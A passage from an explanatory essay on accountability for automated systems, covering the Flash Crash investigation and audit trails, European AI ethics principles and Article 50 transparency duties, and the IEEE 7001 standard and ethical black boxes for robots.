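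The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes what it takes to merge such records. Investigators first have to translate them into the same format, which introduces errors. They then need a shared field, such as an order number, to link a broker's entry to an exchange's entry for the same order. Without one, they may have to match entries by hand or may fail to match them at all. The main system for requesting data from brokers covered only completed trades, so it left out orders that traders had changed or cancelled, which are often important when investigators suspect manipulation.

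Clock errors can also make it hard to tell which trade caused which. Suppose that a trade in Chicago at exactly 2:45:10 causes a program near New York to sell five milliseconds later. If the New York clock runs 20 milliseconds slow, the sale will appear in the records 15 milliseconds before the trade that caused it. An investigator who trusts both timestamps will mistake the effect for the cause. An error that small would hardly matter with human traders, who need a good fraction of a second to react.

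To trace events through a system of interacting machines, investigators need records in a common format, identifiers that follow an action from one machine to the next, and clocks that agree to within less than the machines' reaction times. None of this requires anyone to publish a program's code. Later proposals for flight recorders in robots and for records of what AI agents do rest on similar reasoning.

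### Disagreement about the cause

Early press reports suggested that a trader had mistyped an order for Procter & Gamble shares, according to Encyclopedia.pub, but regulators had discounted trader error by the first weekend. The joint report gave a central role to the fund's sale, which ignored price, but also blamed the nervous market and how other programs responded.

CME Group thought this overstated the sale's role. It replied that the fund's orders were legitimate and made up less than 9 percent of E-mini volume while the program ran, and that the program made more than half its sales as prices were rising. These facts are compatible with the joint report, which says that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. But they count against the idea that the sale was enough by itself to cause the crash, since the program sold the other 40,000 without driving prices down again.

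The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) used the futures exchange's records to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six categories, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. They concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the version published in 2017, also titled *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues instead emphasise that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

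Both findings can be true, because quick reselling does little harm when there are many other buyers but can speed up a fall when there are few. An engineer looking for a fault in one of these programs on May 6 might have found the program working just as it had on May 5, in which case the harmful behaviour was emergent.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His software kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as it moved, so they rarely traded. To other traders' programs, these orders looked like heavy selling to come. According to the CFTC, they made up between 20 and 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini for part of May 6. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing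 and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

Sarao's guilty plea established that he deceived other traders, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had used the same technique on many days when no crash followed, and he switched the software off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He may have helped to scare off buyers earlier in the afternoon. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he contributed to the crash, because spoofing is a crime whether or not prices collapse. The court could therefore punish him without closing the responsibility gap for the crash as a whole.

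Sarao's orders had been in the exchange's records all along. In May 2010 Duffy told senators that the company's staff had reviewed a period with more than 3 million system messages and found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. Even with one venue's complete, time-ordered record, five years passed before anyone was charged. Such a record makes it possible to trace a cause, but investigators still have to know what to look for.

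### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading, or confines it to a range of prices, once a price has moved by a set amount. It works even if no one knows why the price moved. In 2010 the American stock market already had a market-wide circuit breaker, but its first threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and the Dow's largest loss on the day of the crash was just over 9 percent.

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares. It later replaced them with a system that keeps each share within a band around its recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. At most times of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges also banned stub quotes. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute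 pause in overnight trading of stock index futures whenever a contract moves by more than 3.5 percent within an hour.

Like a price cap on the fly book, these rules work even if nobody knows which programs are trading, and they act as fast as the programs do. Explaining the E-mini's fall took until the autumn, so a regulator who insisted on understanding it first could not have intervened during the crash.

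But a circuit breaker is itself an automatic machine connected to the others, and it can cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses in individual shares and funds made it hard for traders to value a fund when some of its holdings had stopped trading. In January 2016 Chinese regulators suspended a new market-wide breaker after four days, because it seemed to encourage investors to sell before it halted trading. CME Group had urged American regulators in 2010 to apply uniform limits to shares and the futures based on them. This makes sense, because a trader who cannot sell in one market may sell in the other.

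### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The other remedy was meant to help investigators after a crash. On May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders for the whole stock market, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

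Brokers and exchanges report to the database each time an order is received, routed, changed, executed or cancelled. A central processor links these reports into one history. It also assigns each customer a code, so an investigator can follow one person's trades across several brokers.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and their 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million. One reason for the higher cost is that the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the planners had expected about 14.6 trillion records a year.

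Even so, the database covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would not have recorded the fund's 75,000 contracts or Sarao's orders. An investigator of a similar crash today would get the stock market records much faster but would still have to combine them with a separate record from the futures exchange.

Michel and Kruse (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, want the SEC to abolish the database. They argue first that it is unnecessary, since regulators reconstructed the Flash Crash and caught the responsible parties without it. The reconstruction succeeded, but it took nearly five months. The prosecution they cite, that of Sarao, concerned futures, so it is poor evidence for or against a database of share orders.

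Second, they argue that collecting everyone's trades in advance, without a warrant or any suspicion, violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. They also invoke the First Amendment, because buying shares in companies or funds aligned with a cause can reveal a person's associations. Their third concern is security. An official inspection in March 2025 found 28 people whose access did not match their approvals, and four cases of users extracting more data than the rules allowed.

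The SEC has partly met these objections. In January 2026 it ended the requirement to collect names, addresses and years of birth, so investigators must now ask the broker which customer a code belongs to. A thief would learn less from the data, but someone who already knew the details of one unusual trade might still be able to identify the customer's code and trace their other trades.

One group of opponents has also sued, disputing the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In a separate case brought by Citadel Securities and a trade group, a federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025 but put its decision on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC approved a new funding plan in March 2026, and opponents challenged that too.

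On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the plan aims to save more than $100 million a year. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. The American Securities Association, which has called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the proposal, although the data would stay in one database, under government control.

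Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and that comments are due by January 25, 2027. Two compliant firms' clocks could still differ by 100 milliseconds, 20 times the reaction time in the Chicago example. The current plan sets a much stricter limit of 100 microseconds for the exchanges' own electronic clocks. Investigators can therefore often establish the order of events between exchanges, but not always between brokers.

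### Safety, fairness and dignity

The Flash Crash raised problems of safety and fairness, but few writers see a wrong to human dignity in it. The safety problem was that a sound investment could lose most of its price within minutes for reasons unrelated to the company. The main fairness problem arose that evening, when the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, more than 20,000 in total. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold it for $17 did not, and nobody had known the cut-off when they traded. Individual investors who had placed stop orders to protect themselves were among those who sold at the worst prices.

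What people lost had a price in Kant's sense, and cancelling a trade could restore it. The programs treated every order alike, without regard to who placed it. The complaint closest to one about dignity is against the remedy, a compulsory record of everybody's trades, which recalls the German court's warning in 1969 about cataloguing a whole personality. But share orders are a narrow part of anyone's life, and Michel and Kruse base their case on rights against government searches and forced disclosure, not on dignity.

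## The European ethics statement of 2018 and two cars competing for a parking space

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel of fifteen that advises the European Commission, issued its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* in March 2018. The opening examples include programs that trade shares within milliseconds, steer cars, answer calls to call centres, classify people and impose fines. The group proposed nine principles for such machines and put human dignity first. The computer scientist Paola Inverardi later tried to work out what the dignity principle requires when two self-driving cars compete for the same parking space.

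### The argument of the statement

The argument begins with the word "autonomous", which the group usually puts in quotation marks when it describes a machine. In moral philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to choose norms and goals and to live by them, and the group closely links the thinking this requires to human dignity. A self-driving car can choose a route but cannot decide which destinations are worthwhile. The group concludes that no machine, however advanced, is autonomous in this sense, has the moral standing of a person, or can take over anyone's moral responsibility.

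The group says that respect for dignity means keeping "meaningful human intervention and participation" possible in matters that concern people. A manufacturer may automate a production line, but nobody should manage people or make decisions about them the way they manage objects or data, even where the technology would allow it. This principle is close to the German object formula, but the group applies it to companies as well as to the state.

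The argument depends mostly on the claim about intervention, which the group hardly defends. The claim about autonomy could not replace it. An official who is fully autonomous in the philosophers' sense can still process applicants like parcels, so the wrong cannot consist only in the decision-maker's lack of autonomy. At least part of the wrong must be that the applicants have no say. The group also doesn't say who should be able to intervene. If a supervisor can stop the program, a human can intervene, but that doesn't help an applicant who never reaches the supervisor.

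On the basis of dignity, the group demands limits on how programs may classify people, especially without their knowledge. Its worst example is social scoring, which in its view invents "different kinds of people" where there are only people with different properties. The group also wants the law to limit how far anyone may lead people to believe that a program is a human being. Here it appeals to a relational conception of dignity, which requires that people know whether they are interacting with a machine and keep the right to assign certain tasks to a human or to a machine.

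Transparency falls under a separate principle, autonomy. Machines must be transparent and predictable so that users can intervene, or switch them off, when they think this morally necessary. Transparency must therefore come while users can still act. The official report on the Flash Crash explained a great deal, but it came far too late for anyone to intervene.

The group also asked how a world of interconnected AI and "autonomous" devices can be safe, and how anyone could gauge the risks. It answered that developers should strictly test their systems before release for the safety of users and their surroundings, reliability (including resistance to hacking), and the emotional safety of people who deal with the machine. This answer is thin, because a developer usually tests its own product, and the two pricing programs behind the fly book might well have passed such tests separately. The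 group also wondered whether people placed among connected devices would serve as "moral crumple zones", there only to absorb the liability, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Against this it cited meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons.

### Two cars and one space

Inverardi's *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* describes two connected rental cars, A and B, each with one passenger, heading for the same free space in the car park of a big shopping mall. By default, their manufacturers have programmed both cars to look for the free space closest to the destination and, if two cars are heading for the same space, to let the nearer one take it. A is nearer, but the cars exchange messages, and A receives the information that B's passenger is in weak health. A's passenger is disposed to be generous to people in weak health,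 so A leaves the space to B.

Inverardi analyses the case using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the values that a society has collectively accepted and that make or shape its laws, such as European data protection law. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do over and above the law, without breaking it or getting around it. No law in the example requires A to give way, so the decision belongs to soft ethics. The manufacturer must ensure that the car complies with hard ethics and supply a default soft ethics for passengers who express no preference. Inverardi worries about passengers who have moral preferences but no way to communicate them to the car.

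Inverardi's simpler example is a program that manages a queue and serves everyone strictly in order of arrival. The rule is fair, but it may stop a man from giving his place to an older woman behind him. A swap would be easy to program, and no law forbids it. The designers just didn't think of it, but leaving it out has the same effect as banning it. She remarks on how often people now hear that something would be possible "but the system does not allow it".

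Inverardi therefore holds that dignity requires a person to have control over information about herself and over the decisions that autonomous machines make on her behalf. The requirement about decisions goes further than the statement she builds on, which treats the choice of what to delegate as a matter of autonomy. Kant's account gives her some support, because if people have dignity because they can act morally, a car that acts for its passenger while ignoring her moral views leaves that ability without effect. This is plausible when the decision is whether to be generous to a sick stranger. But Inverardi's claim covers every decision made on a person's behalf, including minor ones such as the cabin temperature, where a wrong choice does not violate anyone's dignity.

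Inverardi calls the manufacturers' default "utilitarian", which seems wrong. A utilitarian would compare how hard the longer walk would be for each passenger and would probably give the space to B, whoever was sitting in A. A manufacturer could build that comparison into every car. Inverardi would rather leave the choice to passengers, within the law, so that a generous act expresses the passenger's own values. The drawback is that a sick passenger then depends on a stranger's character.

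The example also works because it has only two cars and one generous passenger. If both passengers are in weak health and both are generous, each car gives way to the other and the space stays empty, much as the two holiday email programs kept replying to each other. If a third car on default settings is nearer to the space than B is, it takes the space when A gives it up, though its passenger may not need it. To avoid both problems, the cars need a shared rule, not different preferences. The rule could be that the nearer car parks if both yield, and that a car giving way can hold the space for a particular other car. Inverardi mentions research on moral agreements between machines, but her example does not include one.

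It is also unclear how someone who rents a car for ten minutes would teach it her ethics. Inverardi proposes that people have their own software, separate from the car, that conveys their moral and privacy preferences to any machine they interact with. This could spare them from setting up every car, but it adds another machine to the interaction, and they would still have to state their preferences once. Inverardi herself complains that cookie consent requests take so much time and effort that people often just accept or refuse. People could easily reduce a questionnaire about their generosity to a similarly simple choice.

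### What the sick passenger has to reveal

B's passenger gets the space because her car sends another car information about her health. Inverardi presents this as a free choice by the passenger, who gives up some privacy in the hope that someone nearby will be generous. Drivers already do something similar when they put a "disabled on board" sign in the window.

Four outcomes are possible, and disclosure helps her in only one of them:

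| | A's passenger is generous | A's passenger is not generous |
|---|---|---|
| B's passenger discloses | B gets the space; A knows about her health | A gets the space; A knows about her health |
| B's passenger says nothing | A gets the space, though its passenger would have given way | A gets the space |

Suppose that the other passenger is generous with probability *p*, that the space is worth *b* to her, and that revealing her condition costs her *c*. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if

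p × b > c.

If one stranger in four would give up the space, a passenger gains from disclosing private information only if the space matters to her more than four times as much as her privacy. A woman who is hiding a diagnosis from her employer will probably keep quiet and walk from a space farther away. Someone who can barely walk will disclose, but it is hard to call her choice free. In both cases, the two halves of Inverardi's principle conflict, because the passenger can influence the other car's decision only by giving up control over information about herself.

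A sign in a window leaves with the car, whereas the rental company might store a message next to the passenger's name and the time of her trip. A healthy passenger in a hurry could also send the same message. Other cars could guard against this by asking for a medical certificate, but then honest passengers would have to reveal even more.

Many places already have a "hard" solution, which is to reserve some spaces for disabled people. A driver proves her condition once, to a public authority, and displays a permit that does not name her illness. She doesn't have to rely on anyone's generosity. Reserved spaces don't help someone who is merely weak after a week of flu, but Inverardi's system might.

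A's passenger also has a claim to transparency. She sees her car drive past a free space, and she may well think it is faulty if she set her preferences months ago. A full explanation would tell her about the health of a stranger whom she may see getting out of the other car a moment later, and the system can owe that stranger confidentiality. The car could instead tell her that it gave way to someone in greater need, as she had set it to do. That would be enough for her to recognise her own preference and change it if she regrets it.

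A driver who gives up a parking space usually waves, and the other driver waves back. This exchange also disappears when the cars settle the matter between themselves. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes a way to notice such losses by separating an activity's goal from its value as a practice between people. When a nurse lifts a patient out of bed, the goal is to move the patient safely into a wheelchair, but the practice also builds a bond that later makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms and take prescribed medicine. A robot can move the patient safely without building that bond. Few people would insist on parking their own cars to keep this exchange of waves, but the method gives some guidance on which tasks to reserve for humans. The 2018 statement, for which van den Hoven was rapporteur, asserts a right to reserve such tasks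 without saying which they are.

### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

Inverardi could have made most of her demands without the word "dignity". Ruth Macklin argued that this is nearly always true when the word is used in medical ethics. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a collection of essays for the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, summarises her case. In her view, "dignity" is at worst a slogan that takes the place of an argument, and otherwise redundant. People who invoke dignity at the end of life, for instance, are asking that patients decide for themselves about life-sustaining treatment. Elsewhere the word stands in for respect for persons, confidentiality, or bans on discrimination and abuse.

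Her objection extends easily to the 2018 statement. Honesty is reason enough to tell people they are talking to a machine, as privacy is to limit secret classification. The group itself derives the ability to intervene from autonomy. In the car park, autonomy protects the generous passenger's wish to give way, and confidentiality protects information about the other passenger's health.

In one reply, *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if respect for a person's worth were the same as respect for their autonomy, neither voluntary slavery nor dire poverty would in itself violate dignity. Only some libertarians would accept that. The article adds that replacing concepts in this way would also eliminate rights, as Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx wanted.

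This argument works against the claim that dignity is only autonomy, but less well against Macklin's full claim, because she also equates dignity with respect for persons and could say that slavery fails to show that respect. The article concedes that "intrinsic value" could replace "dignity" without loss. The remaining dispute is partly about words, but the part about autonomy has practical consequences. Suppose a rental company offers a discount to customers who let its cars broadcast their full medical history. If autonomy is all that matters, a well-informed customer who accepts has nothing to complain about. If people also have a worth that they cannot sign away, there may be things the company should not ask for, whatever discount it offers.

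Another reply concerns people who cannot exercise autonomy at all. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, discusses three infants with devastating brain damage whom British courts allowed to die "with dignity". The courts cannot have meant that doctors should respect the infants' choices. Ryan draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect and argues that treating someone with dignity means giving the morally important facts about them their proper weight and acting accordingly. That is possible even if the person cannot make claims or understand what is happening.

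Ryan contrasts this with the view of Suzy Killmister, who answered Macklin by defining dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles. Killmister's definition fits the queue and the car park well, since in both cases a machine may keep a person from acting on a principle. But it does not apply to the infants, and Macklin could fairly say that it describes a kind of autonomy. Ryan's account includes the infants but does not determine which facts are important. Ryan considers this flexibility a strength, but it makes the account so broad that almost any serious failure of moral judgment about a patient might count as a failure of dignity, which brings back the complaint that the word adds nothing.

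Even so, Ryan's reply is useful when considering machines that care for people with severe dementia. Telling such a person that her companion is a robot achieves little if she cannot understand or remember it. If she still has a claim to some human attention, that claim must rest on something other than her ability to make informed choices.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven make the concept of dignity more specific by looking at how people violate it. They take three kinds of violation from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal: humiliating someone, for example by making him helpless or taking away his control over how others represent him; treating him as exchangeable and a mere means; and rejecting what he has to give, which makes him superfluous. Rejection is clearly different from restricting autonomy, because a man whose skills nobody wants any more may be as free to choose as he ever was. But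 they then count discrimination, job losses from automation and data collection for advertising as threats to dignity. This makes the concept very wide again, conflicts with Kant's view that skill in labour has a price, and comes close to the bare object formula that the German court found too vague.

*The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, found that some of Macklin's critics attacked claims she had not made, while others argued forcefully that dignity does more than she allowed. The cases of consent and incapacity seem to support the second group. Her objection is strongest against the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine, because most people would accept that duty on grounds of honesty alone.

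### The disclosure duty in Article 50 of the AI Act

European law has since adopted that duty. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people know when they are interacting with it directly, unless this is obvious. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments from 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. In October 2026, Munteanu (2026), in *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor*, reported that companies had to meet the transparency duties, while some other requirements had been postponed to 2027 and 2028.

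Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Systems that were on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply with this requirement, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

The official reasons for requiring transparency have changed since 2018. On its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission justifies the obligations by the risks of misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. It also says that people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions and judge how far to rely on it. These are reasons of safety and autonomy, and the Commission does not mention dignity there, which is consistent with Macklin's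 view that dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy.

Some of what the group derived from dignity appears in Article 50 in a weaker form. Organisations must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, which infers feelings from data such as faces or voices, or to biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily features. But Article 50 does not require notice of classification in general, so it does not oblige a company to tell customers that it rates them by their payment history. It also omits the right to reserve tasks for humans, so a customer who learns that the helpdesk is a chatbot gains no right under it to speak to a person. Any right to an explanation of a decision has to come from other provisions.

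The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not legally binding. The Commission approved their content on July 20, 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only once it has formally adopted them in all the EU's languages. The duties in Article 50 do not depend on that adoption.

An earlier draft of the guidelines shows how the Commission understood "obvious". The law firm Covington reports that a coding assistant available only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a video game may count as obviously artificial. A helpdesk chatbot or a robotic pet that imitates how a real animal behaves with people might not. The pet example matters for the care of older people, some of whom may mistake such a pet for a living animal.

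The draft also covered AI agents, although the legal news site Conventus Law notes that the Act itself never uses the word "agent". If a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that this includes contact with third parties during the agent's task. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would have to tell the waiter who answers, as well as the customer who sent it, that it is a machine.

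All these rules require disclosure only where a machine deals with a person. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, lists direct communication with a natural person among the conditions for the duty. Inverardi's two cars communicate with each other, so Article 50 does not require anyone to tell A's passenger that a message from another car changed where she parked. The same gap exists in more serious cases. If a shop's chatbot refuses a refund because another company's program has flagged the customer as a likely fraudster, the chatbot's provider has to make sure she knows she is talking to a chatbot, but Article 50 does not entitle her to learn that the other program exists.

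## The IEEE 7001 standard and the flight recorder for robots

IEEE 7001-2021 is an engineering standard that breaks transparency down into requirements an assessor can check one by one. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) published the 54-page document in March 2022 and lists it as active. Article 50 of the AI Act is mostly about telling people that a machine is involved, while the standard also covers whether the machine can explain what it did and whether investigators could reconstruct an accident. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who helped develop the standard, also proposed a flight recorder for robots with Marina Jirotka of Oxford University. The standard's requirements for accident investigation largely assume such a recorder.

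### Why each group needs something different

In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), Winfield made the "radical proposition" that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. An elderly woman does not need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it, so Winfield divided the people who need answers into five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The IEEE 7001 standard kept these groups.

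*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains how the need for transparency differs between groups. It focuses mainly on robots that follow programmed ethical rules, though most of its reasons apply to other robots too. Users need to know how the machine will behave without long training. Certifiers need its rules in readable form so that they can compare them with a standard, and accident investigators need a record of the moments before the accident. Lawyers need to understand how the robot reaches decisions in general, which its manufacturer may prefer to keep secret. Citizens need to understand enough to decide which machines they want in their lives and to lobby their representatives accordingly.

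Charisi and colleagues suggest a "Why did you do that?" button for users of care robots. When someone presses it, the robot explains its last action, perhaps in synthesised speech. This is fairly easy to build if the robot has a fixed set of responses, because a programmer can write a sentence for each one. It is much harder if the robot learns. A learning system may weigh a million features of a situation, and an explanation short enough to follow will mention only a few. Charisi and colleagues conclude that the explanation must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie".

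That is a problem for the standard, which requires the information to be honest. A simplified explanation can be honest if it describes the main cause and leaves out minor ones, as people do when they explain themselves, but a plausible reason that the software makes up afterwards is not, even if it satisfies the user. An assessor can easily check that a robot has the button, but needs some other way of finding out why the robot acted to check that its answers are true.

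If a robot refuses to let a user outside, the user has nobody to argue with, even if the robot answers truthfully. This matters on a relational view of dignity.

### The levels for users and accident investigators

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that became the standard. It reports that 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI call for transparency, but that they usually define it vaguely or differently from one another. The draft instead gives each of the five groups its own scale from 0 to 5. Each level from 1 up specifies a property, and the assessor decides whether the robot demonstrably has it. Level 1 requires a property that a well-designed robot already has or could easily be given. Some higher levels required techniques that researchers were still developing in 2021.

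For robots, the levels for users and accident investigators are roughly as follows:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play the recording back |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log stores sensor readings, users' commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
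| 3 | The robot can answer "Why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "What would you do if …?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | The draft leaves this level undefined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets level 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may provide the simulation without the written manual. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published standard as having five levels for every group.

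A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A manufacturer could therefore comply by supplying only a manual, which is why Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading. They want manufacturers to report the score for each group. The draft does not specify which scores are good enough. Designers are supposed to decide that through an ethical risk assessment, in which they list the ways the robot could harm people, including psychologically.

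### Scoring a robot teddy bear

The draft's worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. It recognises faces and talks to children through a chatbot that runs on remote servers. Its scores are:

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Parents get a manual that covers risks such as addiction and deception, and there is an interactive online guide for parents and children |
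| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up |
| Certifiers | 2 | The bear has a certificate under a toy safety standard, and certifiers can see how the manufacturer validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear has a data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The manufacturer has done an ethical risk assessment and can show it to them |

The original design had no recorder. The risk assessment found that nobody would be able to investigate an accident, and the scoring assumes that the designers then added one. Without it, the score for investigators would presumably be 0.

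Level 2 still leaves a large gap, because the log need not contain any decisions or reasons. If the bear told a child to climb onto a windowsill, the log could show what each of them said, but investigators could not tell from it whether the chatbot had misheard the child or had understood her and given terrible advice. Much of the explanation would be on the remote servers.

A higher score may also reduce privacy, because more detailed logs may include more recordings of a child in her bedroom. In another example, a fictional company designs a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It chooses level 3 transparency for investigators, with no personal data in the log, and rejects levels 4 and 5 because the machine will have few behaviours and will not learn. This seems a sensible way to use the scale, because the company has to justify the transparency it leaves out and a hospital that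 disagrees can see what to object to.

### What the ethical black box records

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, as an aircraft's flight data recorder does. They call the box "ethical" because they think it would be unethical to operate a robot without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* adds that the law should require one.

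*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) drafts an open standard for the data that a robot's flight recorder stores. It has fields for each motor's target and actual positions, battery level, touch, temperature, acceleration and WiFi status. Other fields hold camera images, sound clips, users' commands and the robot's replies. One field holds a numerical code for the robot's decision, optionally followed by the reason. By default, the box stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, camera images every ten, and commands when they occur. Once its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

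Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot change what the robot does. A "Why did you do that?" function that looked up its answers in the box would break this rule, as the draft acknowledges.

In a sample record, a small wheeled robot turns left. Two of its eight infrared sensors give raised readings, and the decision field contains the code for a left turn with the reason "obstacle detected". A record of movements alone would show only the turn. The robot might have turned the same way because a dirty sensor falsely indicated an obstacle, a user told it to turn, or a motor malfunctioned. The other fields help investigators distinguish these cases. For instance, a camera image may show an empty floor, and a faulty motor will cause a difference between the demanded and actual positions.

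A robot's internal states matter even more when it does nothing. A care robot might stay outside the bathroom while its owner lies injured on the floor. It may not have heard her, or it may have heard her and applied a privacy rule. Its movements are the same in both cases, but the first calls for a better microphone and the second for a change to the rule, which was meant to protect her dignity. Charisi and colleagues therefore want the box to record each step of a robot's ethical reasoning.

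The reason in the log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. A robot with explicit rules can log the rule that applied, but a robot that has learned its behaviour may log another after-the-fact explanation, with the same weakness as the answer it gives when someone presses the button.

### What the simulated investigations found

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the box in staged accident investigations. The Responsible Technology Institute (2023) at Oxford describes the second investigation, about a girl whose attachment to a robot dog becomes addictive and then distressing, partly because a virus changes the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, because it would have been wrong to put a child through the events.

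The third took place in Bristol on February 21, 2024, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* (2024). *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom, "Paul", wore a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. In the script, Paul scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face when the frame stops responding. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and examined the log, which stored 12 values a second.

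They correctly found that the frame had lost power. All the values had dropped to zero because the organisers had disconnected the frame. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement by the frame during the scuffle, but it lacked the readings of Paul's muscle activity because of a fault that day. It also took only one reading a second, so it might have missed a quick shove.

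Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but they also report that zeros could mean that the recorder had failed rather than the frame. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, Paul's testimony that the frame had stopped him from protecting his face supported the correct explanation, that the frame had lost power.

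The investigators found the data hard to interpret and asked for a visualisation tool, which level 5 of the IEEE draft requires. They also thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they saw a risk in this, because logs are persuasive and "tell only part of the story".

This is modest evidence for the box, because it comes from one staged accident and no other team investigated the same accident without the log. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also co-written the project's framework for such investigations. The exercise was probably most useful for revealing practical faults that the recorder's designers had not anticipated.

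*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) sets out that framework and includes a fictional case with several connected machines. An elderly woman, Rose, falls while reaching into a high cupboard, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The robot's log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub linking the devices in her home. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The log also contains faulty sensor data, which makes sense once a cleaner mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week.

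The investigators in the story use why-because analysis. They list what happened and what should have happened but did not, then ask whether the effect would have occurred without each suspected cause. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because it also worked through the hub. The robot's log is enough to justify their recommendation of a backup connection over the mobile phone network, but it could not show whether the fault was in the hub. The hub would need its own recorder for that.

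### Two robots at a crossing

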